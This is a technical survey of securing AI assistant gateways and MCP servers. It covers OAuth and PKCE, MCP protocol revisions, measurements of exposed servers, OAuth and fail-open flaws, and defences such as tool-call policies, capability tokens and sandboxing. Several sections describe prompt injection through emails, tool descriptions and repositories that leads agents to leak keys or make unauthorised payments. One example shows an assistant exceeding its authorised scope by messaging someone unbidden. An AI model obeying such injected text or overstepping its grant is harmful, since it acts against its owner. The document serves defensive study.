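1. The assistant contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells it where to find a description of the server's login arrangements.
2. From this description the assistant learns which authorization server to use. It fetches that server's metadata, which include its name and the addresses for logging in and getting tokens.
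3. The assistant obtains a client ID, which identifies it to the authorization server.
4. It creates a random secret, the verifier *v*, and computes the challenge *c* = H(*v*). It notes which issuer it expects, then opens the login page in the owner's browser, sending *c* and the name of the MCP server it wants to use.
5. The owner logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant's return address with a one-time code.
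6. The assistant sends the code and *v* to the authorization server, which issues a token only if H(*v*) = *c*.
7. The assistant includes the token in every request to the MCP server.

This use of a verifier and challenge is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the one-time code in step 5 can't exchange it for a token without *v*, and can't work out *v* from *c*. An older variant called "plain" sets *c* = *v*, so anyone who sees the login request learns the secret. MCP clients must use the hashed version when they can, and must stop if the authorization server does not announce support for PKCE.

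PKCE matters here because an assistant on a laptop cannot reliably keep a permanent secret of its own. Anyone can take a copy of the program apart and read a password its developer built in.

MCP servers that run on the same machine as the assistant usually skip this process. The application starts them, and they read their credentials from the settings it gives them at startup.

### Changes to MCP's rules, 2024 to 2026

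| Revision | Main changes to authentication |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No requirement for remote servers |
| 26 March 2025 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1, including PKCE |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers state which authorization server they use, and clients name the MCP server a token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients identify themselves through a document on the web |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients check who issued the one-time code and keep each issuer's credentials separate |

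The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not require authentication because MCP began as a way to connect programs on one machine, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An OAuth framework followed in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). Naming the intended server is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens, according to the protocol's June changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

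Registering clients, step 3 of the process above, has been harder to settle. A bank that uses OAuth can register each partner's application by hand. But MCP clients and servers often have no earlier relationship, as Carleton (2025) points out in *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol*. The March 2025 rules recommended dynamic client registration, which lets any program ask for a client ID and get one immediately. This is convenient, but the ID is not evidence of who made the program.

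In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended a different method, Client ID Metadata Documents. The client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes the program's name and permitted return addresses. To use that ID with a different return address, an intruder has to take over the website. But a program on the owner's laptop can still impersonate another program on it, because both use localhost as the return address. Authorization servers must therefore show the owner where the authorization code will go.

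The July 2026 changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates dynamic registration, though clients can still use it with authorization servers that don't support the newer method. Authorization remains optional, so a server that lets anyone connect can still comply with the protocol.

### Counting servers that let anyone in

In *Exposing the Unseen*, an undated post by the security company Knostic, Goldberg reports 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet. His team found them with Shodan, a search engine for machines reachable online, and manually checked 119. All 119 listed their tools without requiring a login.

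Others have cited this search as finding 1,862 servers without authentication, but the manual checks covered only about 6% of them. The search also looked for servers that answered a greeting without credentials, so it probably missed those that require a login first. For ethical reasons, Goldberg's team did not try to use any tools, and a server might list its tools without a login but require one to run them.

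Later scans produced very different totals. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the security company Bitsight had found about 1,000 servers that had no authorization. In May 2026 the internet scanning company Censys counted 12,520 exposed servers at 8,758 addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). These figures don't show how fast the number grew, because the companies may have searched differently.

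Zhou and colleagues searched Shodan and a similar service, FOFA, for candidate MCP servers. They found 28,715 and sent each one an MCP greeting, which left 7,973 live servers. They reviewed 100 of these by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the sampled open servers were for tests or demonstrations and did not appear to contain sensitive data. One was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The search could not find servers on private networks, so the share of open servers among all MCP servers may be different.

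### Flaws in 119 OAuth servers

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the servers that use OAuth. (Goldberg's team also checked 119, by coincidence.) They found at least one flaw in every server, but how they chose the sample affects what this result means.

The researchers started with the 2,428 OAuth servers and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because registering with the others by hand would have taken too long. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authentication and 573 they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. They also removed seven that sent back a code without any action by the user, which left 119 servers.

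The researchers sorted the flaws into nine types in four categories:

| Category | Flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Dynamic registration | The server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | The first login requires PKCE, but the one to the outside service does not | 12 |
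| Delegated authorization | An intruder can change the return address hidden in a routing message | 7 |
| Clients on users' machines | The server accepts requests without PKCE, or with the plain variant | 81 |
| Clients on users' machines | The approval page does not show where the code will go | 72 |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | The server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
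| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | The value linking a reply to its request is missing or predictable | 3 |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | A one-time code works more than once | 6 |

With delegated authorization, the MCP server logs in to another service, such as a note-taking site, for the user. The user goes through two linked logins, and a mistake in either can expose the account. Of the 119 servers, 81 used delegated authorization.

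To find the flaws, the researchers recorded an MCP client's traffic and ran a program that reconstructed each login. Some flaws were visible in the recording, and the program tested for others by sending altered requests. It raised 379 alerts. The researchers checked each by hand, confirmed 325, and found one flaw the program had missed. The paper's figures for individual flaws add up to 335, and the researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

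The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, was letting strangers choose any return address. This follows closely from how the researchers chose the sample, because they selected servers that let strangers register. We can therefore infer little about the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise dynamic registration. The researchers also excluded servers behind company access controls, which probably left out some of the better protected ones.

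OAuth has similar problems outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE downgrade attacks worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE, compared with 68% of all the MCP servers. The two studies used different tests, but the problem seems to have carried over to MCP and become more common there.

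An intruder usually can't exploit these flaws without getting a user to follow a link and approve a login. One server, which gave AI tools access to documents and projects, had two flaws that could be combined in an attack. It accepted a false return address, so the one-time code could go to an intruder, and it didn't require PKCE, so the intruder could exchange the code for a token. Fixing either flaw would have stopped this attack. The researchers did not take over any real accounts, but their reports to the companies led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software flaws.

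The repairs are mostly simple. An authorization server can limit the return addresses that new clients may register, require an exact match at login, show the address to the user and refuse any request without hashed PKCE. The last measure may shut out some older clients that don't support PKCE. For delegated logins, the MCP server can store the routing details itself instead of sending them through the user's browser.

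### Failing open: LiteLLM and Kestra

A gateway can check credentials correctly and still let an intruder in if it mishandles the result. LiteLLM, a gateway that gives programs a single way to reach AI models from many companies, normally requires a LiteLLM key. CVE Program's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of flaw CVE-2026-59822, reports that the key check failed when someone connected to the gateway's MCP interface with a made-up token. Instead of refusing the request, LiteLLM replaced the result with an empty identity and continued.

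The cause was a feature for passing a client's token on to another MCP server. A gateway with this feature receives genuine tokens that are not LiteLLM keys, so a client that fails the key check is not always an intruder. LiteLLM's fallback let the client in after a failed check, before anyone had confirmed that the token was valid anywhere. MCP's rules forbid servers to pass on a client's token, partly so that each service can check that a token is meant for it.

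An intruder could list the tools connected to the gateway, call them and reach the services behind them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026). The damage therefore depended on the tools, and could range from very little with a weather service to the exposure of an entire customer database. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in CISA's KEV Catalog* (2026) points out that the advisory does not mention theft of the keys LiteLLM uses to pay for AI models. A different LiteLLM flaw exposed those keys.

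Version 1.84.0 fixes the problem. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation by 9 July 2026, the day after the flaw became public. Digital Matters reports that CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September and set a deadline of 16 September for repairs. Owners had eight weeks to install the fix before CISA listed the flaw.

Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows, had a different flaw. Its login filter was meant to exempt one public configuration page, but it recognised that page by the end of its address, so it also exempted every other address that ended in the same word. CVE Program's *Kestra* (2026) rates the flaw 10.0, the highest possible severity, because a stranger could create a workflow and use it to run commands with full rights inside the container (an isolated environment) where Kestra runs. Versions 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 fix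 it.

LiteLLM ran its check but ignored the failure, while Kestra never ran its check on the exempted addresses. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would have required LiteLLM to refuse anyone it could not identify, and their principle of complete mediation would have required Kestra to check every address except the exact public one. CyberExperts recommends that owners who can't update Kestra immediately put another program in front of it to enforce this rule. They should also look for workflows they did not create, since an update does not remove those.

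Developers can catch such mistakes by testing what happens when a credential is wrong, missing, expired or badly formed, as well as when it is valid. They should also test what happens when the authorization server doesn't respond.

Failing closed can lock out the owner too. If the gateway has to check every token with the authorization server, nobody can get in while that server is down. A gateway that stores the issuer's public key can keep verifying signed tokens until they expire, but it may accept one that the issuer has cancelled. A robot should have a stop button that works without a login, because refusing the owner is more dangerous than letting a stranger stop it.

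### Checking the server

The client also has to check the server, because it sends the server tokens, one-time codes and the user's prompts. A TLS certificate proves that the client has reached a particular address, but not that the address belongs to the right service. An intruder can get a valid certificate for their own address.

An assistant may use dozens of MCP servers, and each can name its own authorization server. If an intruder runs one of those authorization servers, the assistant can confuse it with an honest one. In this mix-up attack, the assistant starts a login through the intruder's server, but the intruder redirects the browser to the honest one. The owner sees a genuine login page and approves. The assistant then sends the resulting code to the intruder along with the PKCE verifier, so PKCE doesn't prevent the attack.

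To prevent this, the authorization server includes its name when it returns the code, and the assistant compares that name with the issuer it noted in step 4. If the names differ, the assistant must not send the code anywhere. The July 2026 revision made this comparison mandatory for MCP clients whenever the name is present. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement said the check takes little effort and defends against an attack that is more common when one client uses many servers.

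The rule still leaves users of older servers unprotected. If an authorization server has announced that it includes its name in replies, the client must reject a reply without it. Otherwise, the client may continue, which lets older servers keep working. The project expects to make the name compulsory in a future revision.

The comparison also depends on the assistant having recorded the right name. An intruder could publish metadata that gives the legitimate authorization server's name but lists the intruder's own address for exchanging codes. The names would then match, and the assistant would still send the code to the intruder. The OAuth rules therefore also require the assistant to compare the name in the metadata with the address it used to look up that metadata.

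A write-up by felixbillieres describes an MCP SDK that left out this second comparison. The SDK never verified that the addresses in the metadata belonged to the authorization server supposed to have published them. Together with two other missing checks, this allowed an intruder to steal credentials. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* found on 31 July 2026 that this version of the Python SDK still did not validate the issuer. New rules had taken effect three days earlier, but this version followed the November 2025 rules. Developers who rely on such a library have to add the comparisons themselves or move to a version that includes them.

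If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, a client that reuses its saved registration details might send the new authorization server the secret it received from the old one. The July revision requires clients to store these credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them, and to register again when that server changes.

A correctly identified server can still be hostile, or become so after a break-in. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes a flaw that made the client follow references to files or web addresses that a server put in the description of a tool's output. The server could use this to make the client read a file on the owner's laptop or contact another machine on the owner's network. The client has to treat everything it receives as untrusted, even from a server that has passed every identity check.

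## Limiting what a connected party can do

After the gateway has established who is connecting, it has to decide what that party may do. The permissions it grants should limit the damage even if the party turns out to be hostile or careless. AI agents make this harder because a stranger with no permissions can sometimes get an agent to act using the agent's own permissions.

### Access lists, roles and capabilities

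Suppose the owner of the laptop assistant adds a second agent, a finance helper that pays bills. The access matrix might then look like this:

| | Inbox | Outgoing mail | Bank payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | read | send | pay |
| Assistant | read | send | none |
| Finance helper | none | none | pay |
| Stranger | none | none | none |

A system can store the matrix by column, as access lists, or by row, as capabilities. With an access list, the payment service keeps a list of who may pay and looks up each caller, so the owner can remove someone by changing one list. A capability is a single right from a row, in a form that its holder carries, such as a signed token that permits payments. The service checks the token instead of looking up the caller. A holder can pass a capability to a helper without anyone editing a list, but the owner may then struggle to tell who has one.

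A role is a named set of rights for everyone who does a certain job. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) find roles too coarse for agents, because a "support assistant" needs different rights for different customers and tickets. A capability for a whole email service also grants too much. Rules can also use facts such as the time, the recipient or a file's sensitivity, but those facts must not come from the model the rules are meant to restrict.

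### The confused deputy

The stranger's row in the matrix is empty, but a stranger can still benefit from someone else's row. Norm Hardy described the problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells his example. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics in a file called STAT. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose BILL, a billing file in the same directory. The compiler overwrote BILL because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

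The paper defines a confused deputy by four conditions. Let Priv(*X*) be the set of rights that *X* has, where each right (*o*, *r*) pairs an object with an operation. For a user *U* and a deputy *D*:

1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*), so the user lacks the right.
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*), so the deputy has it.
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. As a consequence, *D* performs *r* on *o*.

For an AI system, *D* is the agent and *U* is whoever wrote the text the agent acts on, who may not be the agent's owner. If a stranger's email leads the finance helper to make a payment, all four conditions hold.

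The conditions are too broad to identify an attack. Assuming that users had no right to STAT either, the compiler's normal writes to that file also meet them, even though those writes were part of its job. The definition must also require that nobody meant the deputy to use its right in this way. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) includes such a condition in its description of the problem for agents, where the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

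Capabilities solve the compiler's problem. The user supplies a capability for the output file with the request, and the compiler uses only that capability to write the output. The user can't supply a capability for BILL because they don't have one. An agent is harder to protect because a model chooses which of its capabilities to use, and a stranger's text can influence that choice. Even if the agent chooses the right capability, the text can make it use the wrong bank account.

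### Attacks without a connection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's request, message contents and tool results all as text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. An email containing an injection arrives through the owner's usual mail service, so a firewall, a certificate or a login check on the gateway does not stop it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as a case where an agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Ignoring every instruction in an email would not work, because the agent's owner may ask it to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. In direct prompt injection, a user with access writes a prompt that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as those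 of the system's operator.

An attacker can also reach an agent through its tools. The agent learns what an MCP server's tools do from descriptions that the server supplies, and a hostile server can put instructions in them. It can also add the instructions later, so a review at installation would not catch them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose description changes after the third call and tells the agent to read a configuration file and retrieve keys.

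How much an intruder gains depends on the agent's rights. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported attack in which text in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. With one common type of GitHub token, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access, but summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack.

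### From an invoice to a payment

Surapani and colleagues trace an attack through a system like the one in the matrix:

1. A user authorizes the main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading.
2. The agent reads a message that contains a stranger's text.
3. The text includes an instruction to do something else, such as forward data or make a payment.
4. The main agent passes this on to a finance agent without the read-only limit. **The limit is lost here.**
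5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the payment.
6. The payment service confirms who the caller is, but has no way to know that a stranger's text prompted the request.

The agent can't avoid the second step, because its job is to read the messages. At the fourth step, the finance agent receives a request from a colleague it normally works for and has no record of what the user allowed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers language-model agents particularly prone to this failure, because developers generally don't train models to question whether a prompt's sender has the authority to make the request.

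The limit would hold if the finance agent could use only the rights it shares with the task. Here {pay} ∩ {read} = ∅, so the agent could do nothing for this task.

A designer can place a check at several points between the model and the payment service. Surapani and colleagues find that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the payment service. The check at the payment service can often use only the caller's credential.

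### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose the owner wants the agent to post a summary of her recent emails to her own chat account. The rules might allow the agent to read the last 20 emails and send chat messages to that account. If one email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent might propose doing so, but no rule allows it.

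Writing rules for every request would take the owner too long, so a language model writes them from the request and updates them as the agent learns more. Injected text could mislead this model too, so new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if they allow no calls that the current rules *P* forbid. Formally, *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows. Any other change needs approval. A logic solver makes the comparison, so injected text cannot affect its result.

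Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted attacks. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their assigned tasks as before.

In these tests the system approved every new permission automatically, to represent a careless user. The comparison between old and new rules therefore could not block anything, so the low rates reflect how well the model wrote the rules. Even without updates, the initial rules reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every new permission, the rate fell to zero. On the same benchmark, three programs designed to detect injected text raised many false alarms and missed many attacks.

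Progent assumes that the user's request is honest and clear, and that the rules are correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that updates based on hostile text may loosen them. Progent does not cover attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as those that make it produce a false summary. It also does not stop an intruder who persuades the agent to choose one permitted product over another.

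### Tokens that can only shrink

The rules in Progent can cover a group of agents if one program checks all their calls. When agents belong to different owners, the limits have to be sent with the task. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) puts them in a token. The person or system that starts the task signs the first part, which sets the permitted operations, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of times agents may pass the task on. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed part that can narrow these limits. If any part widens them, the token fails verification.

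With ordinary OAuth, an agent has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. Macaroons, an older design, let the holder narrow a token directly, but any service that can verify a macaroon can also forge one, because both operations use the same secret. AIP avoids this by using public-key signatures.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, apply a similar rule. A token that one agent gives another must keep the same action and resource. It can't allow more calls or expire later than the original, and it must allow fewer further handovers. An agent with a token for five reads of the inbox and two handovers could pass on a token for three reads and one handover, but not a token for a payment.

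Prakash made 600 attempts to defeat AIP, in six categories, and AIP rejected them all. In a working system with several agents, the checks added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the total time. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen passed-on rights or use them in an unrelated session. These tests show that the tokens are hard to use in ways their rules forbid, but they don't measure how often injected text leads an agent to misuse a valid token.

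Tokens would stop the invoice attack only if the finance agent has no other way to pay. If it also has its own permanent credential, it can use that instead of the read-only token. Rights are also hard to cancel, because agents may still be working when the owner cancels the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that a change of permissions interrupt agents during a long task. If nobody can reach the agent, short-lived tokens also help, because they soon expire.

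### Tracking where data came from

A token that permits one payment does not control who receives the money. Information-flow control labels data by its source or secrecy, then restricts what the labelled data may influence and where it may go. Shi and colleagues describe two such systems, CaMeL and FIDES. CaMeL derives the sequence of actions from the user's request so that untrusted data cannot change the sequence, but this requires changes to the agent's design and affects how well the agent does its tasks. FIDES tracks labels through the agent's operations, but someone has to label the data sources in advance.

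AgentCap includes a simpler check. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and certain data fields as trusted, marks free text such as message bodies as untrusted, and lists the arguments to protect, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap refuses a call if a protected argument comes only from untrusted data. For example, an account number that appears only in a stranger's email fails this check, but one that the owner typed passes even if it is also in the email.

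This can also block legitimate tasks. If the owner asks the assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the system would refuse unless the account number was also in a trusted source, such as the owner's address book.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested all of AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions. The last two columns show how often the agent completed the user's task during an attack.

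| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Tasks completed, without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

These results don't isolate the effect of tracking data, because AgentCap also limits how long a token lasts, requires some steps before others and forbids certain combinations of rights. The researchers ran each condition once, so the small rise in completed tasks in the first row may be due to chance. They fixed the policies before the tests, but wrote them knowing the benchmark's tools and user tasks. An owner who doesn't know what requests will come would find it harder to write such policies.

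The check depends on correct labels and a complete list of protected arguments. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments the policy did not protect or unlabelled fields. Others needed only a written reply, which a check on tools does not cover. The paper's sample banking policy protects the recipient of a payment but not the amount, so injected text might still change how much the owner pays a genuine supplier.

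### Confining the tool process

Checking a tool call does little good if the tool doesn't match its description. MCP servers on the owner's laptop are ordinary programs that often run with all the agent's rights on the machine. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a map server whose code secretly sends its requests to an intruder's address instead of Google's. The agent's call looks like a normal request for directions, so a rule that allows map searches would let it through.

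AgentBound runs each MCP server in a confined process with access only to the resources in its manifest, a list of the files, network addresses and secrets the server needs. The idea comes from Android app permissions. With a suitable manifest, the map server could reach Google's address but not the intruder's.

The researchers collected 296 popular MCP servers and showed that software could write manifests from the servers' source code. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. AgentBound blocked most of the threats from several malicious servers in the researchers' tests and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

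This defence assumes that the process cannot escape its confinement and that the manifest contains nothing harmful. Software that writes a manifest from a malicious server's code might include the intruder's address, so a person still needs to review the manifest. Confinement also can't prevent misuse of a resource that the server needs. A mail server must be able to send mail, so its manifest allows messages caused by injected text as well as those the owner wanted.

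### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to beat the defence being tested. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used the same attacks with and without AgentCap, and the main results for Progent also come from the benchmarks' own attacks. Shi and colleagues separately tested an adaptive attack that exploited users' mistakes, and report that Progent still reduced its success substantially. More generally, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks can bypass prompt injection defences by adapting to them.

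The zeros in the table are therefore not a reliable guide to how the policy would perform against an intruder who has studied it and can use AI tools to try many variations. Rewording the injected text does not help against a correct rule, because the rule checks only the call and the source of its arguments. The intruder would instead look for an argument that the policy fails to protect, or a harmful action that it permits.

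### Blocked work and approval fatigue

Defences also reduce how many tasks agents complete when nobody is attacking. With AgentCap, GPT-4o's task completion rate fell by 3.1 percentage points on AgentDojo and 11.7 on InjecAgent. GPT-5.4's fell by 7.2 points on AgentDojo and 5.9 on InjecAgent.

The two teams disagree about how much Progent reduces useful work. Shi and colleagues found little reduction. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the agent completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack and 59.64% during one, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for their own system, AgentCap. They say Progent's rules often allowed only the arguments the model had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls. The size of the gap is uncertain because they were testing a rival system and their settings may have differed from those in the original tests.

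Conflicting rules block some work. In one customer-service policy for AgentCap, the rules for deleting a customer contradicted each other, so no agent could ever delete one. A program that analyses policies before use found the mistake.

Intruders may also be able to turn a defence against the owner. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused call. An agent loses all its rights when its score drops below 0.3, which takes three refusals. This stops an agent from testing the policy repeatedly, but an intruder might disable the owner's agent with a message that causes three refusals.

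The system can ask the owner to approve a call instead of refusing it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of these may have been legitimate, so the figure doesn't show how often users were wrong, but people who approve nearly every request may stop reading them. With Progent, only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

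Surapani and colleagues recommend asking the owner only about important actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The question should show exactly what the agent would do, which data it would use and which sources influenced it, because "Allow this action?" alone gives the owner almost nothing to judge. The owner should also be able to allow the action once or narrow it.

### Fixed rules and changing context

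Surapani and colleagues argue that a program outside the model should make the final decision, as Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor also suggest. Training can make a model propose fewer unauthorised actions, but it rewards a measurable proxy for what the designers want, so the model's aims are not reliable evidence of what the owner has permitted. An external program applies the same rule however persuasive the injected text is, and can record the reason for each decision.

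Fixed rules work less well when the same action is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Siu and colleagues give the example of deleting a file, which may be legitimate tidying or destruction of data; a fixed rule would have to block both or allow both. They propose checking the source of the instruction, the purpose of the task, whether the action serves that purpose, and whether the data may go where the agent wants to send it. This requires knowing which input led the model to act, and they acknowledge that a perfect way to find out may not exist.

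Whether an action should be allowed can also depend on the steps before it. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with access to a calendar, email and chat. Its user asks only for free meeting times. The assistant reads the calendar, searches related emails, infers a conflict and sends someone a message to reschedule. The tools permit each action, but the user authorized only reading the calendar.

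Their system checks whether each call stays within the authority carried over from steps it has already accepted. In a test with 1,008 workflows that should have been blocked, it missed none, while the best simpler check missed 509. The researchers built these workflows from templates of the failures they were studying. On plans that a language model wrote, their system caught 92.8% of the cases and the simpler check caught 68.8%. The prototype also blocks any step that uses the results of more than one earlier step, which would rule out many ordinary tasks.

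Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with few rights and borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan uses up part of a budget, and it uses more as the agent comes closer to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send data outside. The amount is multiplied by 1 with none of the three, 1.5 with one and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third. The agent's planner can see these amounts and choose a way to do the task that uses less of the budget.

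Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and a planner may not respond to prices as its designers hope. In a study the paper cites, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more rights than necessary in over 30% of cases. The limits would still apply to such an agent, because a separate program would issue the rights.

A fixed program can take context into account without letting the model decide whether to allow a request. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of an employee who lets an agent read her mail only while it is inside the company's network. A program can check that condition at each request. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps with a decision from authority to make it. A document can supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory can supply the recipient's address, but neither gives the agent authority to send the report to anyone else.

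On this view, the system can remove rights automatically as it learns more about the task, but only someone with the authority to grant rights can add them. When the user asks for a summary of invoices, the assistant could give up its right to send mail, and no email could give it the right to make payments. The user could still grant that right by approving a request without reading it.

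## Defences that delay an intruder

A limit on password guesses or a waiting period for new devices doesn't keep an intruder out for good. It gives the owner time, which helps only if somebody notices the attack and ends it before the intruder gets through. The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed this as an inequality in his book *Time Based Security* (1999):

*P* > *D* + *R*

*P* is the protection time, meaning how long the defence holds. *D* is the time it takes to detect the attack, and *R* is the time it takes to respond. A safe that a burglar needs 30 minutes to open is good enough if the alarm goes off after one minute and a guard arrives ten minutes later. Without an alarm, the burglar gets in eventually, however strong the safe is.

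Suppose the owner of the laptop assistant reads the gateway's log every evening and can change the password within an hour. An attack that starts just after she has read the log goes unnoticed for a day, so the password has to withstand the attack for more than 25 hours.

Many organisations take days to notice an intruder. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, gives a median of 11 days between an intruder's entry and its discovery in the cases Mandiant handled in 2024. The security company CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* found that criminals in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. The two companies studied different sets of victims, but a few hours of delay does little for an owner who needs 11 days to notice.

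### Rate limits and lockouts

A rate limit caps the number of guesses in a given time. A lockout refuses every login for a while after too many failed attempts. Suppose an intruder has a list of 10,000 common passwords and the owner's password is on it. The table shows how long it takes to try the whole list.

| Secret | At 300 guesses a second | At 5 guesses per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Password on a list of 10,000 | 33 seconds | 21 days |
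| Random 128-bit token | 4 × 10²⁸ years | 2 × 10³³ years |

The limit makes guessing 54,000 times slower. For the password, this gives the owner up to three weeks to notice. It makes no practical difference for the token, which already blocks guessing.

Three weeks is the worst case for the intruder. On average, the intruder will find the password halfway through the list, or sooner if the list begins with the most common passwords. If the owner takes 25 hours to respond, the intruder can make 500 guesses, which gives a 5% chance of finding the password if it is equally likely to be anywhere on the list.

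The limit's effect also depends on whether the gateway counts guesses by network address or by account. If it counts them by address, an intruder with 1,000 addresses can get through the list in 30 minutes. If it counts them by account, the intruder can keep the owner locked out indefinitely by making five wrong guesses every 15 minutes, or 480 a day.

One remedy is to let devices that have already paired log in with their keys while password logins are locked. Another is to replace the fixed lockout with a wait that doubles after each failure. If the first wait is one second, 20 wrong guesses take about 12 days. An owner who mistypes the password ten times waits 17 minutes in total, but an intruder who keeps guessing can still make the owner wait much longer.

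### Slow password hashing

A gateway should store only a hash of each password, so that someone who steals the password file doesn't get the passwords themselves. But the thief can then test guesses on other computers, where the gateway's rate limit doesn't apply. SHA-256 is a poor choice of hash because it is fast, which lets the thief test guesses quickly. Functions such as bcrypt and Argon2 are deliberately slow, and Argon2 can also be set to need a lot of memory.

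A password of eight random lower-case letters has 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. A thief who can test ten billion fast hashes a second needs 21 seconds to try them all. If a slow hash makes each guess take a tenth of a second, a thief with 1,000 processors needs 242 days. Trying a list of 10,000 common passwords would still take only one second, so slow hashing does little to protect an owner who has chosen one of those.

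A slow password hash also delays every genuine login. A hash that takes a tenth of a second on a laptop may take several seconds on a camera's chip, and an intruder can keep the chip busy by sending false logins. The gateway should therefore apply its rate limit before it computes the hash. A random 128-bit token doesn't need a slow hash, because nobody can guess it even at the rate a fast hash allows.

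### Waiting periods for new devices

An intruder who has guessed a password can use it to add their own device, which may keep its access after the owner changes the password. A gateway can guard against this by giving a new device no rights for, say, 24 hours and alerting every device already paired. The alert prompts the owner to respond, and the owner knows how long they have before the new device gains any rights.

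The wait mainly inconveniences an owner who has lost a phone and needs the new one to work the same day. The gateway can skip the wait if the owner confirms the new device on an old one, which an intruder with only the password can't do.

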